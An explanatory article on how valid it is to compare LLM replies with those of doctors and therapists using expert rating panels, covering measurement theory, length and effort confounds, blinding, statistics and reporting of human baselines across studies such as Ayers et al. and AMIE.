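# Expert Panels as Judges of AI Conversations: How Valid Are Comparisons with Human Professionals?

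## What is an expert panel comparison, and what would make it valid?

An expert panel comparison is a method for judging how well an AI system talks with people who want professional help. Practising doctors, therapists or other professionals read two sets of responses to the same cases. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, wrote one set, and members of the profession wrote the other, which serves as the human baseline. The panel scores both sets, and the researchers compare the average scores. The responder is the person or model that wrote a response, and the rater is the professional who scores it.

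Health researchers often use human judges of this kind. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people assessed LLM output. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) had a narrower scope and included ten studies, none of them a randomised trial. Six compared a model's replies directly with physicians' replies, and in five of those, raters found the model's replies more empathetic.

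### Why panels, and where the practice comes from

An open-ended conversation has no answer key, unlike a multiple-choice examination. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) contrast such conversations with the board game Go, where every game ends in a win or a loss. They built AMIE, a Google research system for diagnostic conversation. They could check its diagnoses against the condition each case described, but they had no such check for whether it listened well. Treatment decisions have the same difficulty. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) point out that two physicians with the same patient and information may decide differently because their circumstances differ. Automatic measures that count the words shared by a response and a reference text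 help little, since a good reply can use none of the expected words.

The professions had faced this problem long before, when assessing their own trainees. For much of the twentieth century, medical examiners relied on the "long case", in which a student saw a single patient. Rangiah (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*, recounts that performance with one patient poorly predicted performance with the next, and that candidates did not face comparable challenges. The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) replaced the long case. Every candidate passes through the same timed stations, and examiners fill in prepared checklists or rating scales. Gleeson, who helped devise the OSCE, describes the first one in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* (2026). It took place at Dundee in June 1977, with 20 stations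 and more than 100 final-year students in one morning. Gleeson wanted to remove the "luck of the draw". Many stations now use patient-actors, who are trained to play a patient from a written case. Tu and colleagues adopted this format almost unchanged, testing AMIE and 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios with patient-actors, by text chat.

Psychotherapy also uses trained raters, who score a therapist's skill in a session of cognitive behavioural therapy on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). The scale has 11 items, each worth up to 6 points. Clinicians in the training programme described in *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* had to score at least 40 points on a recorded session with a real client. *An evaluation of the effect of an educational intervention*, a trial with Australian social workers,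 used nearly the same design as current AI comparisons, but without an AI. Two reviewers, who did not know which condition they were watching, scored videotaped consultations with actors on the closely related Cognitive Therapy Scale.

This ancestry gives the method some credibility, though less than it might seem. According to *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, evidence that a scale works does not "travel" with the scale. Researchers have to gather it again for each new population and use. When a student takes a careful history, an examiner can assume much else about them because they have spent years on hospital wards. Those assumptions aren't justified for a language model that earns the same marks on the same checklist.

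### The chain from case to claim

*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains measurement theorist Michael Kane's framework, which treats any assessment as a series of inferences: from a performance to a score, from single scores to performance across the whole test, from the test to real life, and from real life to a decision. A panel comparison has the same structure. Researchers choose a case, a human and a model respond, someone removes the identifying marks, practitioners score both responses, the researchers average the scores, and they make a claim about ability or care. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) followed all six steps in Kenya in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, and their study shows where each step can fail.

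The team began with vignettes, fixed written cases that each call for a single reply. Kenyan nurses had written them, and the team drew 507 by stratified random sampling. This step assumes that the chosen cases represent the ones the conclusion will cover, which can be wrong even when every case is well written. In the AMIE study, most scenarios contained a disease to find, but Tu and colleagues acknowledge that most assessment in primary care consists of ruling disease out. A responder that over-diagnoses would look better in that sample than in a clinic.

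Fifty-one medical graduates, more than half with less than a year's experience, wrote answers by hand as if advising a nurse, typically in 10 to 15 minutes. Five models from mid-2025 (GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma) were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya. The median clinician answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Comparing the two sets assumes that differences come from the responders and not from the response conditions (the time, instructions, information, length limit and incentive each side had).

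The team then concealed the source of each answer. Blinding is meant to keep raters' opinions of AI from affecting how they judge the text, but it fails if they can still tell which answers came from AI. Mwaniki and colleagues concede that length and structure may have revealed the source of some answers.

Six family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 domains. The comparison assumes that scores for "omission of critical information" measure omission. Clinicians averaged 2.58 on this domain, and the models averaged between 4.16 and 4.68. The difference may partly reflect gaps in knowledge, but it may also partly reflect length, since one side wrote several times as much. The researchers raise this possibility and note that the longer answers contained little more irrelevant material.

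Averaging a responder's scores assumes that the mean describes how it generally performs, but the mean can hide a single dangerous response. If a responder scores 5 on 99 cases and 1 on the hundredth, where its advice would kill the patient, its mean is 4.96. It would rank above a responder that gives safe advice and scores 4 on every case.

The final step is to check the claim itself. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, reduces this to asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Mwaniki and colleagues conclude that the models' answers were more accurate and safer in controlled written tasks, but warn against reading the scores as superior real-world clinical performance. Even a claim that matches the test is not enough to justify deployment. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is highly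 reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because acting on its results led to needless biopsies and often did not help the men.

More evidence for one link does not make up for a weakness in another. Five thousand more vignettes, for example, would make the Kenyan averages more precise but would not remove the difference in instructions. Cook and Hatala advise researchers to test their most doubtful assumption first, but researchers often fail to do so.

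### Reliability and validity

Four terms from the theory of measurement sort these worries.

Ratings are reliable if another rater, or the same rater a week later, would give much the same score. A score has construct validity if it measures the quality it names. This quality, or construct, is something abstract, such as empathy or competence, that nobody can observe directly. A score has criterion validity if it predicts or tracks something else important that researchers can observe, such as whether patients take their medicine. A result has external validity if it holds elsewhere, with other patients, languages, settings or versions of the model.

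Reliability is the easiest of the four to demonstrate, so researchers often use it in place of the others. An invented example shows why this is a problem. Two doctors score four replies to a woman who has found a lump in her breast and whose mother died of breast cancer. Their rubric, the written list of criteria, has only one item, empathy, scored from 1 to 5. Without noticing it, both doctors start at 1 and add a point for each sympathetic phrase. Afterwards, the woman rates how well each writer understood her.

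| Reply | Sympathetic phrases | Doctor A | Doctor B | The woman's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The doctors agree on every reply, so any agreement statistic would be perfect, but their score is a count of phrases. The third reply addressed the mother's death in one plain sentence, which meant more to the woman than anything else she read, yet it received a score of 2. The score lacks construct validity. It also lacks criterion validity if it should track whether she felt understood.

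Studies sometimes rely on agreement in this way. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three licensed clinicians rated 267 AI-generated therapeutic responses on seven dimensions "to validate" the evaluation framework. They reached 96% exact agreement on whether responses were adequate. That is good evidence that the three shared a standard, but agreement cannot show whether the responses that meet it help people.

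A more direct test is to change something that should not affect the score. *TherapyGym* (2026), which describes a system for training and evaluating therapy chatbots, did this by adding cognitive behavioural therapy vocabulary to sessions. The average number of marker terms rose from 1.87 to 6.38, but the score on the CTRS dimensions barely changed, from 0.232 to 0.228. The two doctors' rubric would have failed a check like this.

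Comparisons between humans and models carry an extra risk because, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions, construct validity in one condition does not guarantee equivalent measurement in another. For example, empathy ratings might track empathy quite well among doctors, whose replies are all short, but track length once a model's longer replies are included.

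*Mind Companion* (2026) illustrates a different mismatch. Eleven experts, blind to the source, compared GPT-5.2's replies with the original human therapist's in ten excerpts. They rated overall therapeutic quality at 5.30 for the model and 3.52 for the therapist. They also judged that 90% of the model's replies and 38% of the therapist's fitted Acceptance and Commitment Therapy, one school of treatment. If the therapist was not attempting that therapy at those moments, the 38% reflects a choice of method and is weak evidence about skill. Seven of the eleven experts also had basic or no knowledge of the therapy.

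*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. "These physicians scored these answers higher" needs very little, while "The model is more empathetic than doctors" needs all four properties and probably evidence from several studies.

### What each scoring format can show

The simplest format is a preference judgment, in which the rater sees two responses and picks the better one. People find this easier than assigning numbers, and the result is a win rate. A win rate only ranks the models, so one that wins 90% of pairs may give slightly better responses or much better ones, and both models' responses may be excellent or both may be dangerous.

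A five-point scale measures how much of a quality a response has, provided that raters mean the same thing by a 3. Richter and colleagues pooled studies that measured empathy with one five-point item and studies that used the CARE measure, a ten-item questionnaire covering matters such as listening and shared decisions. Both produce an "empathy score", but CARE covers far more of what empathy means. Some researchers collect both scores and preferences. In *ChatThero* (2025), a study of a chatbot for addiction recovery, two physicians rated five dimensions from 1 to 5 and also chose between matched responses from the chatbot and a baseline.

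Liévin and colleagues tested a later version of AMIE against 21 primary care physicians. They derived preferences from separate five-point ratings instead of asking raters to choose between responses. The median results were 47% wins for AMIE, 7% wins for the physicians and 49% ties. Ties included cases with identical ratings and cases that a rater had marked as not applicable. Two responses that both earn a 4 need not be equally good, and raters who had to choose might have favored either side in those ties.

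Professional skill scales such as the CTRS come with a threshold, so they can support a claim that a responder meets a standard even with no human baseline. *A quantitative process evaluation of a feasibility randomised controlled trial* reports that the revised version runs from "incompetent" to "expert", with 3 as the minimum acceptable level. But the threshold must be applied carefully. One outside clinician scored 20 *TherapyGym* sessions and gave the specially trained model an average of 0.689 of the possible score, against 0.189 for the untrained one. The 0.689 should not be compared directly with the therapists' pass mark of 40 out of 66 (about 0.61), because the clinician used nine CTRS dimensions rather than eleven, and the developers themselves treat the exercise as an independent check by a single rater.

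Yes/no criteria suit specific facts, especially about safety. At the third visit in Liévin and colleagues' scenarios, specialists judged 98% of AMIE's management plans free of significant errors and 89% of the physicians'. The meaning of those figures is clear. But yes/no criteria give a barely adequate answer the same mark as an excellent one, and whoever writes the list decides what matters. When OSCE checklists came in, one examiner complained to Gleeson of "intellectual boredom", and others felt that they had lost the freedom to judge.

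### Two claims that sound alike

A model that outscores professionals may be better than the help people now receive, and it may also be more capable than a professional working under the same conditions. Researchers and journalists easily confuse these two claims, but each needs a different human baseline.

Suppose a doctor writes replies rated 3 in the two minutes she has between patients, and replies rated 4.5 when she has twenty minutes. A model's replies are rated 4. The model's replies are better than the ones her patients actually get, but she is more capable than the model. Medical educators draw a similar distinction with a pyramid that George Miller proposed in 1990. *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) describes its levels, which rise from knowledge, through the application of knowledge, to skill in a simulated setting ("shows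 how") and finally performance at work ("does").

For the first claim, the human responses should be a fair sample of ordinary care, including rushed replies. For example, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's responses with physicians' replies on Reddit in 2023, though a public forum may not count as ordinary care. For the second, the AI and the professionals need equivalent conditions, which someone has to define. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial spreadsheets, does not report a human pass rate, on the grounds that it would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, and that none of these has a standard setting.

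Identical conditions may also favour one side. AMIE and the physicians both worked through text chat, and Tu and colleagues consider the comparison fair as long as both sides keep to that medium. They had optimised AMIE for text chat, while the physicians had two practice sessions in a format that doctors rarely use for consultations. The result supports the second claim only for text chat. It does not support the first claim because, as Tu and colleagues state, the study did not sample the care that patients usually get.

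The Kenyan study does not fit either claim neatly. The clinicians answered in a workshop, away from their shifts, and the team discarded 231 low-quality or incomplete answers before analysis, so the baseline is not ordinary care. The two sides also did not have the same chance, because Mwaniki and colleagues did not design the tasks to be equivalent. The clinicians gave brief advice to nurses whose competence they could assume, while the models could include everything relevant. The researchers add that some of the lower human scores may reflect sensible restraint where drugs and tests are scarce. The ratings do establish that six experienced family physicians, using that rubric, scored the models' long answers well above the short notes of mostly junior doctors.

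## Did the human and the model answer under the same conditions?

A reply's score depends on the responder's ability and the conditions under which they wrote. In one of the earliest and most cited comparisons between doctors and ChatGPT, those conditions differed in nearly every way. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, tested whether a chatbot could answer people's medical questions well. US privacy rules kept them from giving it messages from a health system's patients, so they used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members. Anyone can post a question there, and health professionals answer as volunteers after moderators have checked their credentials.

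The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022 and kept the first reply from a verified physician in each. In late December 2022 they pasted each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saved the answer. Three raters from a team of five licensed health professionals read each question with both replies. The replies were in random order, with phrases that identified the chatbot removed. The raters chose the better reply and scored both from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for empathy.

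The raters preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 judgments. They gave it an average of 4.13 for quality against 3.26 for the physicians, and 3.65 against 2.15 for empathy. ChatGPT's replies were also about four times as long, averaging 211 words against 52. A quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer.

One person, for example, had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. In three sentences, the physician said the person would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye, and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT began with sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, named the symptoms that call for a doctor, and said at the end that blindness was unlikely. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply.

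### Which way each difference pushes

The physicians were unpaid volunteers who didn't know that anyone would score their posts for empathy. This almost certainly favours ChatGPT in the results, but the size of the effect is unknown because nobody recorded how long the physicians spent. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, a collection of comments from independent academics, James Davenport of the University of Bath points out that the physicians knew they were writing in public, while ChatGPT writes as if to one person. He calls the study "far from being a level comparison" on empathy.

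Neither side had the patient's medical record. Nello Cristianini, another of the academics who spoke to the Science Media Centre, defends the study partly on the ground that both sides saw only the same text. He is right about that, but the lack of a record probably disadvantaged the doctors more, because a family doctor can usually look up what a patient is taking and may have known them for years. The missing record favours neither side if the claim is only about answering strangers on a forum. It probably favours ChatGPT if the claim is about a clinic, although Ayers and colleagues did not test ChatGPT with a record.

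The length of ChatGPT's replies also worked in its favour. When the researchers looked only at physicians' replies longer than the median, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. Lengths were still unequal in that quarter, where physicians' replies started at about 62 words, while three-quarters of all ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. The longest phys­icians' replies may also have come from the most committed volunteers, so the drop could reflect effort as much as word count.

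The ratings for a question about a head injury suggest that raters were responding to something besides information. The physician listed the danger signs that would mean going to hospital. The three raters gave this list 4.67 for quality and ChatGPT's longer answer 4.33, but they all preferred ChatGPT's answer, which they had scored twice as high for empathy.

The five raters were also co-authors of the paper. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the scores even though the replies carried no names. If the raters hoped for a striking result and could recognise the chatbot, they would favour ChatGPT. A sceptical co-author would favour the human replies, so the direction of this bias is less certain than for length or effort.

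Some conditions worked against the model. The researchers gave it only the question, without saying who it was writing for or what a good answer would contain, and they used its first response. GPT-3.5 was also far weaker than later models. These handicaps make the result stronger evidence of what a chatbot can write, but they don't make the physicians' posts a better measure of what doctors can write.

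### What counts as one observation

Ayers and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 75.0% to 81.8% for their main result. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* independent observations is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so the width of the interval depends on what counts as one observation. The published interval is what 460 preferences out of 585 would give if every rating were independent. But three people judged each pair of replies, and all three will tend to agree when one reply is plainly better.

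If the three raters had always agreed, the study would effectively have 195 observations, and the interval would run from about 73% to 84%. The right width, given this overlap, is somewhere between that interval and the narrower one. Each rater also judged about 117 pairs on average, which creates a further dependence that neither interval accounts for. The main finding still holds, since even the wider interval is far above 50%. The average scores for quality and empathy avoid the overlap problem because the researchers first averaged the three ratings of each reply.

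For the longest quarter of physicians' replies, the published interval is 54.0% to 69.3%, which again fits treating the ratings as independent. But that quarter covers only about 49 of the 195 questions, and 49 independent observations would give an interval of roughly 48% to 76%. So the study may not be able to rule out an even split where the lengths are closest.

### Asking the chatbots to be brief

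In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (2024), Chen, Parsa and colleagues returned to r/AskDocs for 200 questions about cancer and tried to remove the difference in length between the physicians' and chatbots' replies. The physicians' replies averaged 125 words, so the researchers told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude to stay within that length. The two OpenAI models came close, averaging 136 and 140 words, but Claude averaged 198. Six specialists in cancer and palliative care scored the replies, three to each, and still rated all three chatbots above the physicians for quality and empathy.

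The GPT-3.5 result is the most useful of these, because Ayers and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the model on the same forum. In that study, it wrote four times as much as the physicians and led by 0.87 points on quality and 1.50 on empathy. In the later study, it wrote about as much as the physicians and led by 0.25 and 0.74. Its lead on medical accuracy, 3.31 against 3.16, was not statistically significant. The questions, raters and physicians all changed between the two studies, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to length alone. Still, we would expect the gap to shrink like this if length had inflated the earlier scores.

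Even when average lengths are equal, the two replies in a pair can differ in length. The confidence interval around the physicians' average length was 34 words wide, against 6 for GPT-3.5, so the physicians' replies varied far more, and in many pairs one reply must have been much longer than the other. The physicians' replies were also still forum posts. Chen and colleagues speculate that doctors may put a different amount of effort and commitment into an anonymous forum than into a real relationship with a patient, and that this may help explain why the physicians' scores varied more.

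### Giving therapists the same task

A Danish team avoided the forum problem by asking professionals to write replies for the study. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) examined an internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy programme for functional somatic disorder, a condition of persistent and disabling bodily symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Patients work through material online while a therapist supports them, mostly by written message. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their plan before they collected any data.

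Four psychologists who had worked as therapists in the programme answered invented patient messages. The researchers gave them a short instruction and a condensed outline of the treatment, and put the same outline in the model's prompt. They asked both the therapists and the model for replies of 800 to 1,200 characters, the typical length of therapists' replies in a trial of the programme. The therapists had up to 30 minutes per message, a limit meant to resemble the pressure of ordinary work, and took a median of 18. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model that the researchers compressed to run on their own hardware, as a hospital with confidential data might. They used its first output every time.

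The therapists and the model exceeded the length limit by a similar amount, with median replies of 1,587 and 1,674 characters respectively. Fifty-four psychologists and doctors then rated the replies to five messages. Overall quality was almost identical, at 3.96 for the therapists and 4.00 for the model. The therapists scored slightly higher on helpfulness (3.93 against 3.85), the model scored slightly higher on professionalism (4.25 against 4.11), and both averaged 4.13 for keeping to the treatment programme. The only clear difference was in empathy, where the model scored 4.31 and the therapists 4.08.

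| Study and model | How the human replies arose | Typical length, human and model | Quality, human and model | Empathy, human and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Volunteers' forum posts | 52 and 211 words | 3.26 and 4.13 | 2.15 and 3.65 |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Volunteers' forum posts | 125 and 136 words | 3.00 and 3.25 | 2.43 and 3.17 |
| Lamm and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Written for the study, up to 30 minutes each | 1,587 and 1,674 characters | 3.96 and 4.00 | 4.08 and 4.31 |

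Raters in different studies may use the rating scale differently, so it is safer to compare the gaps between human and model than the scores. The gap in quality almost disappears as the conditions become more alike. The gap in empathy also shrinks, but some of it remains in every comparison, so it is hard to attribute all of it to hurried doctors. The extra empathy may not always have been welcome, though. Some of the Danish raters wrote that the model's replies were generic, too empathetic and not challenging enough, and that they might encourage patients to keep avoiding things.

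Several conditions in the Danish study were still unequal. The therapists wrote in Danish and a translator put their replies into English, while the model wrote in English. The translator tried to keep the therapists' quirks, but any loss of nuance would have affected only their replies, so the translation probably favoured the model.

The researchers had also revised the prompt repeatedly, checking trial outputs each time, until they judged the replies appropriate. The therapists had no equivalent trial runs, although they had experience of the programme. The final prompt asked for professional, empathic and helpful replies, three of the five qualities the raters later scored. That would help the model if the therapists' instruction did not name them too.

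The choice of model, by contrast, favored the therapists. Llama 3.1 70B was old and fairly small by 2026, and the team had not trained it for the task. Lamm and colleagues reasonably call this a conservative test, since newer and larger models should do at least as well. But the therapists had to work without the patient records, telephone calls and earlier messages they would normally have.

With so few messages, the close scores are also weaker evidence of equality than they appear. The 95% interval for the difference in overall quality is narrow, from 0.13 points in the therapists' favour to 0.21 in the model's, but it reflects how much the 54 raters varied. Five other messages might have produced a different result, however many people rated them.

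### Matching, adjusting and rewriting

The most direct remedy is to match the conditions before anyone writes. Napiwotzki, of Hannover Medical School, and co-workers gave trainee therapists and language models identical tasks and equivalent training material. In a study described in Psychiatric News (2025), Acevedo and colleagues gave a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 the same scenario and 45 minutes each with a role-playing patient. The psychiatrist used only Zoom's text chat. Seventy-five mental health professionals, who did not know that an AI was involved, scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. Of the professionals, 43% rated the psychiatrist "very skillful," compared with 16% for ChatGPT.

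GPT-3.5 easily beat short forum posts but lost to an experienced psychiatrist who had time to work on the therapy task. The tasks were very different, and one psychiatrist can't represent a whole profession, but the opposite results are a good reason to check what the humans were doing before judging who performed better.

Matching conditions has limits because the same rule can affect the two sides differently. A 30-minute limit constrains a psychologist but not a model that finishes in seconds. A length limit mostly constrains the model, if the model follows it, which Claude did not do in the cancer study. The same channel may also suit one side better, as in the AMIE study, where physicians used an unfamiliar text chat. Researchers also need to know what they want to claim before they can choose which conditions to match.

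If the replies already exist, researchers can try to adjust for length statistically. In its simplest form, they fit an equation such as

score = *a* + *b* × source + *c* × length + error,

where source is 1 for the model and 0 for a human. The coefficient *b* then estimates how far apart the two sides would be at equal length. For this to work, there must be human and model replies of similar length to compare, and often there are hardly any.

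*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared clinicians' actual replies to 59 patient messages in Stanford's electronic record system with language models' replies to the same messages. Thirty volunteers from a research registry rated how satisfied they were with the replies. The AI replies, from a Stanford version of GPT, averaged 3.96 out of 5, and the clinicians' averaged 3.05. The AI replies were also much longer, with a mean of 1,471 characters (standard deviation 392), compared with 254 (standard deviation 199) for the clinicians', so the two sets probably overlapped little in length.

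Kim and colleagues checked how satisfaction varied with length separately for the clinicians' replies and the AI's. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 0.23 standard deviations of extra satisfaction for the clinicians. For the AI, the figure was 0.10 and not distinguishable from zero. If someone used these results to correct for the gap of about 1,216 characters, length would account for about 1.4 standard deviations of satisfaction using the clinicians' figure (1,216 ÷ 199 × 0.23), but about 0.3 using the AI's (1,216 ÷ 392 × 0.10). The correction depends almost entirely on an assumption about lengths at which one side wrote almost no replies. A straight line also can't represent the plausible possibility that going from one sentence to a paragraph raises satisfaction but going from four paragraphs to five does not.

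Adjusting for length can also discount real merit. ChatGPT's reply about the bleach was longer partly because it included the useful instruction to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes. An equation that gives every word the same value would discount that instruction as heavily as padding of the same length. Researchers who adjust for length should report results with and without the adjustment, since one compares the replies as written and the other estimates how they would compare at equal length.

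A third option is to rewrite all the replies in one style. An editor turns each reply into, say, 120 words of plain prose with the same layout and the same advice, and the panel scores the edited versions. This should reduce the influence of length and polish, and make it harder to guess who wrote what. But the editor has to decide what matters when cutting 211 words to 120, and has to invent something when expanding 17 words to 120. Empathy is the hardest quality to preserve, because in a written reply much of it is in the wording. If another language model does the rewriting, the human replies also become partly machine-written.

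The Danish translation shows the danger of rewriting only one side's answers. Researchers who rewrite answers should put both sides through the same process and have clinicians compare the medical content before and after. Having the panel score the originals as well, with different raters for each version, would be more informative. If the model leads only in the originals, its lead came mostly from presentation.

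### Is length part of what the model offers?

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared therapists' answers with those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and found that the models wrote at length when nobody limited them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that AI drafts of replies to patients are generally longer than what clinicians write themselves. One might therefore object to matching the conditions or adjusting for differences between them, because a model doesn't get tired and can explain everything to everyone, and a patient who benefits from that won't care that the doctor was busy.

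The objection is sound when the claim is that a model gives people better help than they get now, because correcting for the doctor's lack of time would hide a real difference. The Stanford study is much better suited to testing this claim than the Reddit study because its clinicians were actually replying to their own health system's patients. If those patients receive 254-character replies, it is fair to compare those replies with whatever the model would send.

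Even then, the panel has to score how much a reply helps, not how it looks. A short message in a patient's record may follow a long appointment or promise a phone call, and a rater who sees only the message will miss this. Long replies also take time to read, and none of these rating scales accounts for that. In the Stanford study, the raters were volunteers who had not sent the questions, so they were not waiting for an answer or frightened by a symptom. Their higher satisfaction supports the claim but doesn't prove it.

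The objection fails when the claim is that the model is more capable than a professional. A model can be patient with almost no sacrifice, while a doctor has to take the time from another patient. If the model's lead disappears once the doctor has 20 minutes, the lead was due to the doctor's schedule. That may still be very important, since no health service is likely to give its doctors 20 minutes for every message. It is a good argument for having a model draft replies, but it is little evidence of whether the model understands medicine or people better than the doctor does.

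Ayers and colleagues cautiously concluded that chatbots might help to draft replies for doctors to edit, and called for trials of whether that improves care. Their data support trying this, but not ranking ChatGPT above doctors in general, because the study measured neither ordinary care nor doctors' best work.

### Borrowing the human side from older studies

Some researchers collect no human responses and take their human baseline from the literature. Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, did this for a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. Sixty-five university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry about giving presentations, each had one 30-minute session with it. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale. The researchers then pooled 18 earlier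 studies in which raters had used that scale to score human therapists.

In *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, Dolan (2026) reports that the chatbot averaged 38.1 points after adjustment, compared with 40.3 for the human therapists. It reached the pass mark of 40 in 30 of its 65 sessions.

The chatbot's sessions were the same in every comparison, but whether it scored above or below therapists depended on which older studies supplied the human score. Herbener and colleagues report standardised differences, which divide the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores. Against 17 of the studies, the chatbot scored lower than therapists, with a difference of −0.296. Against the six that the researchers judged to be of high quality, the difference was −0.083, too small to distinguish from zero. Against the five of medium quality, the chatbot scored higher,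 with a difference of +0.516. Since the overall figure is below both of these, therapists in the remaining studies must have received much higher scores.

The high-quality studies do not establish that the chatbot matches human therapists, because even a rigorous study can test different clients under different conditions. The students' problems were mild, which probably made the chatbot's task easier than that of therapists who treated people with a diagnosis. The designers of the scale meant it for audio or video recordings, and raters cannot judge tone of voice from a transcript. The graduate students also knew that they were scoring an AI, which could have made them harsher or more generous. Herbener told Dolan that the comparison was indirect, and that the clients' types of problems and the raters' norms could have biased it.

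Baselines borrowed from earlier studies take little work and can cover far more therapists than one team could recruit. Herbener and colleagues also usefully show how the answer changes with the choice of studies, which a single pooled figure would have hidden. For a firmer comparison, a team could obtain some of the older recordings, transcribe them and mix them with the chatbot's transcripts, so that the same people score both without knowing which is which. That would remove the differences in raters and format, but the clients would still differ.

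### What authors should disclose

Readers can work out which way a mismatch biases the comparison only if the study describes the conditions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that covers these conditions. They wrote it for AI developers who publish tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but its items on human baselines transfer easily to medicine and therapy.

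Authors should report how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them, including anything about recruitment that could bias the sample. They should give the human results with a measure of uncertainty, describe any important differences between the human and AI tests, and state how much time participants had and what resources they could use. For full marks, they also report what motivated participants to do well, how long participants actually took and any signs that they weren't trying. Human results taken from an earlier publication need the same details, and such baselines are weakest in this respect.

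McCaslin and colleagues give a sample paragraph describing an imaginary panel of 15 experts who earn $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores, whereas a doctor on Reddit is unpaid. They warn that a human group without enough time, tools or incentive may set an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In health care, the same mistake makes a model look more ready to treat people than it is. This is arguably worse, because it leads to less caution rather than more.

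The Danish paper already reports much of what the standard covers, including the therapists' experience, their time limit and the time they took. Ayers and colleagues could not have reported most of it, since nobody timed the volunteers on r/AskDocs or knows what they looked up before they posted. STREAM is only a reporting standard, so a study could satisfy every item and still make an unfair comparison. It also has no items written for conversations, so studies that compare replies to patients should add the length limit for each side, the language each wrote in, how familiar the professionals were with the channel, and whether each side was told which qualities the raters would score.

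## Does judging a written vignette tell us how a model does in a live conversation?

The writer of a vignette does part of the doctor's work by deciding which symptoms matter, putting them in order and leaving out most other details. The responder only has to interpret the symptoms and reply. In a live conversation, the responder also has to find out what is wrong, judge when to ask and when to listen, and notice when the other person has misunderstood. A panel that scores a single reply can't assess these skills.

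Models' diagnostic performance on written cases appears to be a poor predictor of their performance in live conversation. Two research teams tested the same models both ways, and the models did much worse when they had to gather the information through conversation. For empathy and therapeutic skill the evidence is less direct, because it comes from different models in different studies.

Researchers have five main designs to choose from, listed here from the least realistic to the most.

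| Design | What stays constant | What the panel can't observe | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply to a vignette | Every word of the case | Questioning, pacing, repair of misunderstandings, anything after the first reply | Professionals' time to write and rate |
| Reconstructed session | The client's original messages | How the client would have reacted to the model | Permission to use transcripts, and hours of manual work |
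| Simulated user played by a model | The instructions to the simulated user | How real people hold back, ramble or misread | Very little per conversation, plus checks on realism |
| Patient-actor | The case, and often the actor | Real fear, and what real patients leave out | Actors, training and scheduling |
| Real person seeking help | Very little, though randomisation can balance the groups | What the other responder would have done with the same person | Recruitment, consent and live safety supervision |

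### One reply, with nothing to find out

In *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues (2025) used the simplest design. Eight trainee therapists and six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, answered questions about ten written scenarios. In one, a patient cries after failing to complete a difficult task in therapy. Each respondent guessed what the patient was thinking and feeling, said how they would continue, and wrote a reply. Two licensed psychotherapists then rated the answers without knowing who wrote them.

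Before training, the models averaged 4.33 out of 5 for empathy and the trainees 3.14. The gap was larger for anticipating the patient's emotions, at 4.69 against 3.36. After a workshop and five weeks with the training materials, the trainees' empathy score rose to 3.64, while the models' score, with the same materials in their prompts, stayed at about 4.35.

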